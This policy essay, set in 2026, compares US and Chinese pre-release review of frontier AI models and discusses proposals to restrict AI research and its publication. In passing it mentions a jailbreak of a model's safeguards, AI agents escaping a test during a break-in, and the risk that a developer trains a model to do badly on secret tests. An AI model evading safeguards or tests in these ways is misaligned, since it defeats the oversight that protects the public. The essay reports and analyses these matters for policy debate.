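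The controls legally concerned foreigners, but Anthropic got them lifted by changing a safeguard that applies to all users, and foreigners regained access along with everyone else. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what, if anything, Anthropic had done about foreign access. This suggests that Commerce used export law to review the model's safety. Lutnick's statement that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 supports that reading.

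### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's review began before Anthropic's was over. OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to the government for about a month, and on June 26 it released the model to only around 20 companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected to need government approval for each customer.

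Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent partners' names to the government, which gave feedback. In its own announcement, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said more mildly that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It also said that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and from people who defend computer systems. OpenAI went along because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release.

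OpenAI said that Sol, the strongest version of the model, had not reached the "critical" level for hacking in the company's safety framework. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. CAISI did additional testing anyway. The administration cleared the model on July 7, according to Axios' *Scoop* of July 8, 2026. OpenAI released it to the public on July 9, 13 days after the limited release.

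Sam Altman said OpenAI had made many changes during its talks with US officials but did not say what they were, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Outsiders therefore know that the review affected the release, but not whether it made the model safer.

### The framework nobody can read

The administration finished its framework by the August 1 deadline and went over it with companies at the White House on August 4. Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that Google also attended and that the companies present agreed to the arrangement.

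Officials had earlier sent a draft to some companies, which returned edits. But nobody at the meeting was allowed to scan or photograph the final version, so even the companies that will follow it are working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* of September 9, 2026.

The order and leaks suggest that a developer with a promising model asks the government whether the model is covered. Axios' *Scoop* of August 4, 2026 reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed one (the developer keeps the weights to itself) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. One person familiar with the framework told Axios that in effect the government says to industry, "you know what I mean". The NSA's benchmark may define the terms for hacking, but both the benchmark and its threshold are classified, and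 officials share them with developers only "as appropriate".

If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days. The model stays in a high-security environment, few employees may use it, and detailed logs record who does. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and no single agency is in charge. The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners. Nobody outside the process knows the criteria for choosing them, or whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner.

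Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release rather than early versions, so the government tests something close to what the public will get. But this also means a model can be used internally for months before any official sees it. That may well have happened with the research model behind the July break-in at Hugging Face.

The US framework exempts open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Yet a review before release matters most for these models, since nobody can withdraw them afterwards. The exemption has a practical reason, which is that a voluntary scheme depends on companies that want to stay in the government's "good graces", as a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and Chinese developers of open models don't care about that. But the exemption also covers American companies,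 so a developer could avoid the review by releasing its model's weights.

The White House chose not to publish the framework, even though it is unclassified. An official told Axios for *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that unclassified documents need not go out to everybody. The benchmark is classified, and there are good reasons to keep its test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them and an attacker could learn which weaknesses the government worries about. It is much harder to see why the deadlines, the responsible officials or the criteria for trusted partners should be secret.

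On September 9, a coalition of more than 25 groups, from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that officials may need to withhold some parts, but argues that Congress can't write good AI laws without seeing how the administration reviews models now. It also warns that rules known only to the largest companies could help those companies keep their position. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) adds that the White House had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its discussions. Being left out harms a small company only if it builds something near the threshold, but the company can't tell whether it has done so without knowing the threshold.

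The framework was still unpublished on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), and there has been no sign of it since.

### Whether this is licensing

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, who works on technology policy there, makes the most detailed case that the United States now licenses frontier models. Conner argues that the president's officials set the standards, choose who gets a model early and decide when the public may have it, and that these steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. On this view, the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, and OpenAI's agreement two weeks later shows that the threat worked.

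People with quite different politics say the United States now has a form of AI licensing. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, says the country has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it a "backdoor licensing regime".

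In response, the administration points to the disclaimer in the order. The Congressional Research Service also says the order stops short of formal licensing, and warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. No law punishes a company for skipping the review. OpenAI described its limited release as voluntary, in contrast to what had happened to Anthropic.

Some evidence counts against Conner's account of OpenAI's motives. Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic lost its models. Fear of the same treatment therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may still explain why OpenAI accepted a list of 20 customers that it had not expected.

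No leading American developer has yet publicly refused a review and released its model anyway, so the best evidence of whether reviews work like a permit requirement is how the government behaved in June and July. It acted much like a licensing authority. It kept two companies' best models from most customers, asked for changes, and then announced or confirmed its approval. A company in Anthropic's position would have found this hard to distinguish from a permit requirement.

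This is less clearly true now. By early September OpenAI had released Astra, the first of its models to reach the company's highest risk level for hacking. GPT-5.6 had to wait even though it had not reached that level. The government may have been satisfied with Astra's safeguards, or it may have become less strict. Outsiders can't tell which, because they haven't seen the standard or the results.

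If this informal system is licensing, it gives developers less protection than the 2024 Senate bill, which would have set deadlines and allowed appeals. The system has no published criteria and no appeals. Conner worries that a president could use it to favor friends, for example by naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to find out because the list of partners is secret.

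Conner thinks the government should keep some of this power. The center has argued that a president may need to act against a dangerous model, and Conner concedes that the restriction on Mythos may have been legitimate. The proposal is for Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure of the reasons, court review and possibly a congressional override. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic similarly supported a government power to block unsafe releases, as long as a law sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

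### What Anthropic's candor cost it

Anthropic said publicly in April that it had built an unusually dangerous model, and two months later the government forced it to withdraw that model's successors. The timing alone does not show that the disclosure led to the restriction.

Anthropic's disclosures about Mythos probably helped bring about the review system as a whole. Conner says that Mythos triggered the June order. The administration had repealed the previous president's requirement to share safety test results, and it would have had much less reason to look at models before release if Anthropic had kept quiet.

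Anthropic's candor is less closely linked to the June 12 directive, whose immediate cause was Amazon's report on Fable 5, the version with the strong safeguards. Candor may still have mattered indirectly. Because Anthropic had described Mythos as so dangerous, any way around Fable's safeguards sounded like a way to reach Mythos, and the company had to spend two weeks arguing that it wasn't. Anthropic had also said at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible, but that warning didn't protect the company when somebody found one.

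OpenAI's experience suggests that a reassuring assessment would not have helped much. The company reported that GPT-5.6 was below its critical level but still had to limit the release. In both cases officials had their own information from weeks of previews or testing and did not depend on what the company told the public.

Politics is another possible explanation. Since February the Department of Defense had been fighting Anthropic in court over the department's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". Officials who already distrusted Anthropic may have acted on weaker evidence than they would have required against a competitor. OpenAI received a request and kept about 20 customers, while Anthropic received an order and lost all of its customers. With only two cases, nobody can separate the effect of candor from the effect of the dispute.

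The companies seem to have concluded that they should tell the government more, and sooner. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also notify officials of significant jailbreaks, send them its threat reports before publication and supply computing power for their tests. On July 21 Google said that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. None of this gives the public new information, and it may delay the threat reports if officials ask for changes.

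Anthropic also wanted a common way to judge jailbreaks, so that a minor one would not cause another shutdown. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began to draft a scale with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attack then requires
- how easily somebody else could find the technique

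Anthropic says it would have scored low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things. The company also opened a program for outside researchers to report Fable 5 jailbreaks to it. If officials adopted the scale, the government's decisions would be more predictable. But a scale drafted by developers could lead them to classify an embarrassing jailbreak as minor.

Commentators abroad and in foreign policy drew different lessons. Lawfare published an article arguing that the sudden cutoff had taught foreign governments and businesses that depending on American AI is a risk, and that they would turn to Chinese and open models. According to the article, Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, grew from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Much of that growth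 must have come before June, so it is weak evidence of the cutoff's effect. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, RUSI, a British defense think tank, was more concerned that decisions about who may use a model were moving from open politics into national security.

### The September accord

On September 29, six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page document with Trump. Its full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Some reports shorten this to the Accord on Super Intelligence and others to the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

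The accord is separate from the secret framework and covers what happens inside the companies. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, and no release depends on it.

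At first it had no deadlines. On December 3, administration officials met the six companies and set some, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models in critical areas. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and the board committee will aim to have met to review compliance. The published terms do not require the companies to release the auditors' findings.

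The Cato Institute, which criticized the June restrictions, likes the accord's flexibility, especially that companies can choose an auditor that has no government license. This also lets a company choose a lenient auditor. Cato suggests that the accord may have some legal force after all, because the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that breaks a public promise. If so, companies have a reason to keep their promises vague.

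Cato's main complaint is that the accord lists the companies' duties but sets no limits on the government. Nobody has said who decides whether a company's controls are "robust", whether passing an audit protects the company from further action, or whether the government can still use export controls as punishment. As far as anyone can tell from the text, a developer could lose its model a month after passing its audit.

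### China's registration of AI services

China's system is older and much larger. In 2023, seven government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on August 15. Under the measures, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, if it offers the public a service that can influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice this covers nearly every public chatbot. Although the official term for registration means "filing", a company normally waits until the regulator accepts the filing before it opens the service to everyone. Baidu, for example, opened Ernie Bot to the general public on August 31, 2023, after the government approved it.

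The company applies through its provincial internet regulator. It submits a report on its own security assessment, its rules for labeling training data, its list of blocked keywords and the questions it used to test the model. Provincial officials review the file and test the service before the national regulator decides. A company that builds an app on a model someone else has already registered goes through a simpler local procedure.

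A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024 lists 31 risks, from content that undermines state power to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions that cover all of them. Each test must use at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of another set that it should answer, a limit meant to discourage companies from blocking everything sensitive.

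These are precise pass marks, which no American rule provides, but most of them measure how well a company controls content. The document mentions in passing that models might one day deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these risks. A model could meet every requirement and still be as good at hacking as Mythos.

The regulator also tests models with its own secret questions. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials tested models in batches, often on politically sensitive subjects and on President Xi Jinping. One developer told the newspaper that its model failed at first for unclear reasons, so the company asked its peers and guessed at what to change. The model passed on the second attempt, after a process of several months. Anthropic similarly received a directive that did not explain the government's concern.

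The regulator publishes a list of registered services, with the name, company, province and date for each. An app must show its users which registered model it runs on. The list had 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year, and more than 600 by November 2025. The regulator does not publish the test results, the companies' assessments or the applications it turned down. A separate registry of algorithms, which began in 2022, includes a short public description of how each algorithm works and what it is for.

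In China, a developer can train a very capable model and use it for research or internal work without registering or applying for anything, as long as it does not offer the model to the public there.

China's economic planning agency said on November 3, 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). These standards could cover training and internal use, the stages that the US and Chinese governments now know least about. The announcement leaves unclear whether developers would need approval at those stages or would only have to follow the standards.

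### What each country keeps secret

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Voluntary review, with export controls available | Mandatory registration |
| What is covered | Closed frontier models; threshold classified | Public services that can influence opinion |
| Standard for passing | Unpublished | Minimum scores published; officials' own questions secret |
| Decisions | No official list; officials and companies announce some | Official list of accepted services; refusals unpublished |
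| Test results | Public only if the developer publishes them | Public only if the developer publishes them |

Chinese companies can read most of the rules before applying, and Chinese users can check whether a service is registered. The United States has no such list for users, and companies there have to ask officials what the rules are. American developers can, however, argue with their government in public. Anthropic published its objections within hours of the directive, and OpenAI criticized its own review on the day it submitted to it. Much of what outsiders know about the American system comes from those statements and from leaks. A Chinese developer would take a much greater risk by publishing its disagreements with the regulator.

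The two governments also have different things to hide. Publishing China's test questions would reveal which subjects it censors most closely, while publishing the NSA's benchmark would reveal which kinds of hacking it considers most dangerous. Outside researchers cannot check in either country whether a model that passed deserved to pass.

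## Limits on AI research and its publication

Neither the American nor the Chinese release review stops a company from running an experiment or publishing a new training method. Some people want governments to control this earlier stage too, and they propose three kinds of restriction. A research permit would require scientists to get approval before certain experiments, which would tell the government more about their research. A research ban would forbid a whole line of work, such as building AI that improves itself. Classification would make certain findings secret and publishing them a crime.

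### Permits for experiments

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Training runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The permit threshold is 10,000 times lower than the 10^26 in American state laws, so it would cover many experiments as well as products. Training DeepSeek's R1 model, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, would have been illegal.

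The draft would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so someone with 16 unmonitored chips could reach the permit threshold but would struggle to reach the prohibited range.

Much important research needs less computing than the draft's permit threshold. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of these innovations with the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 operations, a tenth of the threshold. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. However, ideas that work in small experiments often fail in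 large models, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test them and would become easier to detect.

Scher also discusses a permit that doesn't depend on compute. Organizations likely to do dangerous work would register their research plans with an authority, which would review them in advance. Ethics boards already review experiments on people this way, and the FDA reviews plans for clinical trials. Scher expects automated review to be much faster than either. Registration would mostly prevent accidental violations, but would also make it harder for deliberate violators to claim they had misunderstood the rules.

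Research is hard to regulate because nobody can reliably predict what it will lead to. An official reviewing a finished model can test it, and one reviewing a large training run at least has a forecast based on compute. An official reviewing a new idea about algorithms has only the researcher's description, and the researcher may not know what the idea will lead to either.

### Bans on kinds of research

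The MIRI draft would also ban some research outright. An international body would decide which research is "controlled", meaning that governments monitor it, and which is prohibited. Restricted research includes training methods that greatly improve general-purpose models or reduce the compute they need, methods for spreading training across many unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Countries would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

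Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is necessary here because better algorithms would undermine limits on compute and eventually force governments to monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to around two years of progress at the threefold yearly rate they assume.

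This argument assumes that the world keeps making AI chips, as the draft allows. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) compare several plans for a halt, including a worldwide stop to the production of new AI chips, which they think might delay dangerous AI by decades even without limits on algorithmic research. The need for a research ban therefore depends partly on letting chip production continue, and people who care more about free inquiry than about new chips might prefer to stop chip production instead.

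Their possible measures include tracking key researchers, protecting companies' algorithmic secrets, and an instruction to "define and prohibit algorithmic progress research". They think governments are technically ready to track people, but that defining the forbidden research would take significant work.

Politicians have mostly chosen the narrower target of AI that improves itself. In September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced plans for a bill that *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) calls the Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban AI that can improve itself and change its objectives without human input, at least until federal safeguards exist, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. Auditors inside every frontier company would report to a new agency, and developers who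 disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorized system could face criminal penalties.

The campaign group ControlAI had asked for something similar in its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), which called for a US regulator to license frontier developers and prohibit "autonomous self-improvement", among other dangerous capabilities. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues to prevent superintelligence for two decades, includes a similar prohibition. One commenter on the plan objected that a rule against AIs improving other AIs would address few additional dangers and be too unpopular to pass.

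Some proposals would delay or monitor the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. In November 2026, Dario Amodei suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which contains no bans. Federal evaluators could ask developers for internal figures on AI-driven research, including how much of the work no human reviews, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides's office.

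The monitoring bill looks like the best first step, because a ban or a waiting period can't work until officials can measure how much of the research is done by AI. It also avoids a problem with the Sanders and Casar ban, which could make such figures evidence that a company had broken the law.

The legal scholar Peter Salib doubts that AI self-improvement is as likely as most people assume. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026), he argues that an AI able to build a more capable successor would have the same reasons as humans to fear that successor. If so, regulators should concentrate on other risks. But a company can direct its models to do AI research even if the models would not choose to, and the bans are mainly meant to stop companies from doing that.

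### How nuclear research became secret

Nuclear scientists began keeping their research secret before any government required them to. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard withheld a paper from publication in February 1940 because he feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb. Other physicists did the same. According to a history quoted by Mark and Scher, the most important paper they withheld was probably one on how carbon absorbs neutrons. It indicated that graphite, a form of carbon, would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity.

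Szilard's case is good evidence that withholding one result can matter, though the Germans' own mistake helped. It is weaker evidence that AI researchers could do the same, because Szilard had to persuade a small group of physicists who had a common enemy. Leading AI companies compete with one another and employ about 5,000 technical staff, by MIRI's estimate, and roughly 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

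After the war, Congress made secrecy compulsory. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons or the material for them is "restricted data" unless the government decides to release it. This information is "born secret" because nobody has to stamp it as classified. The rule covers private and university research as well as the government's own, so even a physicist working alone could create a state secret. In 1954 Congress loosened the rules to let industry develop nuclear power, and wrote in the new law that a "free interchange of ideas and criticism" was essential to scientific progress.

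Mark and Scher regard the act as the best model for classifying AI research. A separate law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, lets the government stop inventors from publishing or even using inventions that affect national security. The MIRI draft cites both laws. It would also have each country set up a secure way for researchers to report forbidden discoveries they make by accident.

Governments guard uranium and plutonium, so knowing how to build a nuclear bomb is not enough to make one. Someone who learns a better AI training method needs only chips to use it, and chips are on sale. Preventing misuse would therefore depend more on secrecy for AI than it did for nuclear weapons, and a single leak could do more damage.

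### Why a release permit is easier to defend in court

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts presume that prior restraint, a government act that forbids speech before publication, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop The New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Under the standard from that case, the government can block publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

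The government came closest to meeting the standard in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a magazine, planned to print an article that supposedly explained how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked it, reasoning that people must be alive to benefit from free speech. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter with much of the same information. No higher court reviewed the judge's decision, so it doesn't bind other courts, and whether "born secret" is constitutional remains unsettled.

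Mark and Scher expect a court to treat the classification of AI research like the ban on that article. Research papers are speech, particularly in universities, and the government would have to show that a particular paper threatened immediate disaster. The government had seen hydrogen bombs explode, but when Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, nobody had seen AI cause comparable destruction. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI agents can escape a test and do harm, but a judge probably wouldn't consider 41 compromised machines comparable to the destruction caused by a hydrogen bomb.

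They are more optimistic about permits for releasing a model. First, they think the weights may not be speech. Weights are numbers that instruct a computer, and engineers don't discuss trillions of them one by one the way they discuss training algorithms. Second, even if weights are speech, a permit is an "administrative" prior restraint, which courts sometimes accept, as with parade permits. The permit law must set clear standards, require a quick decision, let the applicant go to court, and make the government justify a refusal.

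That last requirement is a problem for approval regulation, which requires the developer to prove that its model is safe. A regulator might have to approve a model whenever the evidence is inconclusive, which would defeat much of the purpose of requiring approval.

The four safeguards are unnecessary if a court decides that the permit regulates what a model does, regardless of the ideas it expresses. The rule then only has to be substantially related to an important government interest, and Mark and Scher think preventing AI disasters would qualify. But if a safety test checks whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon, a court may treat the rule as a restriction on content, which must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

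Governments seldom pass that test, but the US government did in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups even peaceful skills, such as resolving conflicts, and did not require proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. Mark and Scher conclude that a permit regime could be justified by future harms, and that courts would accept the risk of biological weapons as a justification more readily than the risk of losing control over AI.

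Research bans fall between permits and classification. Mark and Scher warn that if the First Amendment protects AI development, an outright ban on it comes close to a classic prior restraint. The MIRI draft forbids running certain experiments and publishing or teaching their results. The ban on running experiments would probably hold up better under the First Amendment than the bans on publishing and teaching, because an experiment is mainly conduct rather than speech.

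### The case that code and weights are speech

The main precedent on software is less favorable to permits than Mark and Scher's conclusion suggests. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. US export law treated encryption as a weapon, so Bernstein needed a license to publish the code or discuss it freely with foreigners. In *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a federal court ruled that source code, the version that programmers write and read, is speech. The court struck down the licensing scheme because it lacked deadlines and proper judicial review.

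An appeals panel agreed with Bernstein in 1999, but distinguished source code from object code, which only machines read. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before a final ruling. The opinion is therefore not binding precedent, but a badly designed AI permit could fail in court on the same grounds.

Mark and Scher compare weights to object code. Opponents reply that a language model's function is to produce language, so nobody can separate what it does from what it expresses. They can also appeal to the rights of listeners. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh points out that the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, even though its authors have no free-speech rights under the Constitution. On this view, people have a right to read a model's output even if the model has no such rights.

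Another objection is that mandatory safety tests would change models' output on other subjects. Developers don't fully understand the side effects of training, and safety training can worsen a model's political biases. Adjusting a model to pass a government test could therefore also change the opinions in its output, even if no one intended to censor them.

Scientists who study the inside of a model can also argue that they publish and compare weights to learn from them. This makes some open releases more like Snuffle than Mark and Scher allow. The argument is less convincing for a commercial model that few people will ever examine.

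Courts since *Bernstein* have mostly avoided the question. They have upheld rules on software that breaks copy protection, simulates nuclear reactors or helps people print guns, usually because of what the software does. Those decisions favor release permits, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software or a language model's output is speech.

### Why Congress would have to act

Courts now expect Congress to state clearly when it is giving an agency power over a question of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used this principle, the major questions doctrine, to strike down a plan that would have changed how the country generates electricity. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency can require permits for frontier models in general or classify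 AI research, and that a new law would have to grant those powers explicitly.

The Biden administration's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, which is meant to secure supplies for national defense. Mark and Scher think the Act is a poor basis for keeping a product off the market, although nobody had successfully challenged the order before Trump revoked it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic instead. Anthropic complied, so the episode didn't settle how far export law can reach.

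A new law would also need to let the agency move quickly. Under the usual procedure, the White House can take 90 days to review a major draft rule, the public gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House can take another 90 days to review the final version. Together these steps can take seven to eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI permits and classification from much of this procedure. Exempting classification is risky because public comment may be outside scientists' only chance to object before a subject becomes secret.

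### What secrecy would do to safety research

Many findings make AI both safer and more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly, began largely as a way to make AI do what people want. It also helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. Better methods for revealing a model's hidden abilities help testers find dangers, but they also help users get more out of the model. Mark and Scher cite an experiment in which training models to write insecure code sometimes made them malicious on unrelated subjects. Developers need to know about this risk, but people could also use the finding to make a malicious model.

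The MIRI draft restricts research based on its effect rather than its purpose, so it would restrict even a safety technique if the technique greatly improved general-purpose models. Once the technique was classified, only the company that found it and the officials who classified it would know about it. Competitors might keep using a less safe method because they hadn't heard of the better one.

Outsiders would also find it harder to check companies' claims. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. Anyone who knows the technique and has access to those models can repeat that test. If the government had classified the technique, only people with a security clearance could repeat it, which would exclude most university researchers and nearly all foreigners. A company could still announce that its model was safe and cite classified evidence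 that its critics weren't allowed to see.

A general exemption for safety research would help honest researchers, but companies could relabel other work to qualify. A law that exempts specific kinds of information would be better. It could keep training recipes secret while guaranteeing the right to publish test results, accident reports and evidence that a safeguard fails. But a convincing description of a failure sometimes reveals how to cause it. In those cases, the government could clear independent researchers to see the full evidence and publish their conclusions.

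Reviewers could also learn fewer of a company's secrets. Scher describes software that would read the company's code and report only possible violations to inspectors. But the company might trick the software, and inspectors would need proof that the software had examined all the code. Scher also warns that governments could use research controls for political repression or to suppress legitimate work. A board that included outside scientists and had to publish how many papers it blocked, and its general reasons, would make such abuse easier to notice.

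### What biology's rules suggest

Biologists have dealt with similar problems for half a century. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, they agreed on voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms. Scher and colleagues note that the guidelines prohibited some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Asilomar shows that scientists will sometimes accept limits on their own work, but those limits applied to laboratory work and left scientists free to publish.

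Publication became the main issue in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. This was dual-use research, meaning it could help protect people or harm them. A US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. But health officials in countries with bird flu might have needed those details to recognize a dangerous strain, and there was no working system for sharing the details only with people who needed them. After the teams revised their papers, the board changed its mind, and the journals published both in full in 2012. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to get an export license before publishing.

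For AI, the lesson is to set up the system for sharing restricted findings before anyone needs it. The board saw the papers only after the work was complete, when its choices were to publish them, cut parts of them or suppress them. The US government then moved its review earlier, requiring agencies from 2012 to look for risky projects among the research they funded. They used a list of 15 dangerous microbes and toxins and seven types of experiment, such as making a disease easier to transmit. The government later required universities and other institutions to set up their own review boards.

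Most biologists can tell from a short list that the rules don't apply to them, but research that isn't on the list can still be dangerous. AI research would be harder to cover with a list because the same training method can improve a model at both medicine and hacking. The biology rules also depend mainly on federal funding, which an institution can lose if it breaks them. Frontier AI companies pay for their own research, so a similar review board for AI would need legal power over private work. Its decisions on publication would face the same First Amendment challenge as classification.

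## How a permit changes the incentive to test and disclose

Every permit and review described so far depends on evidence that comes mostly from the developer. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when a company will reveal what it knows about its product and when it will avoid finding out. Most of this work is about ordinary products, but it helps predict which features of a permit regime would encourage or discourage testing.

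### Silence as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains why a company might reveal everything even if no law requires it. A seller offers a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet, but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said "at least three" and charged more. Whatever the seller says, buyers assume the lowest number consistent with it, so the seller might as well give the exact number. Economists call this unraveling.

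Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) gets the same result and applies it to regulated firms that try to persuade a regulator. Firms disclose everything only if the regulator can tell when something is missing. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts, and finds that the seller reports the most favorable ones. The buyer knows how many facts exist and discounts the report accordingly. But a reader who sees five reassuring results in a system card may not know whether the developer ran five tests or fifty.

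The theory doesn't fully apply to AI, so disclosure laws may still be needed. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of AI markets in which buyers can't see quality, notes that unraveling is often incomplete in practice and that developers can pick which benchmark results to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also found that companies disclose less about their models' risks than about their models' capabilities.

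As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, developers know much about their models that outsiders don't, including what safety problems arose during development. But they have to test a model to find out whether it has dangerous abilities, so a developer that discloses none may not have tested for them.

Claims about safety are also hard to check. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's claim that its model can't help build a biological weapon is more like the doctor's.

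Finally, the theory relies on buyers to punish silence by paying less. A business that buys a coding assistant has little reason to pay less for it just because the same model might help a stranger attack a hospital. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models journalists as a substitute for regulation. The journalists find out which developers are careful and tell users, who can then refuse the product. This would work much less well if the harm fell mostly on people who aren't users.

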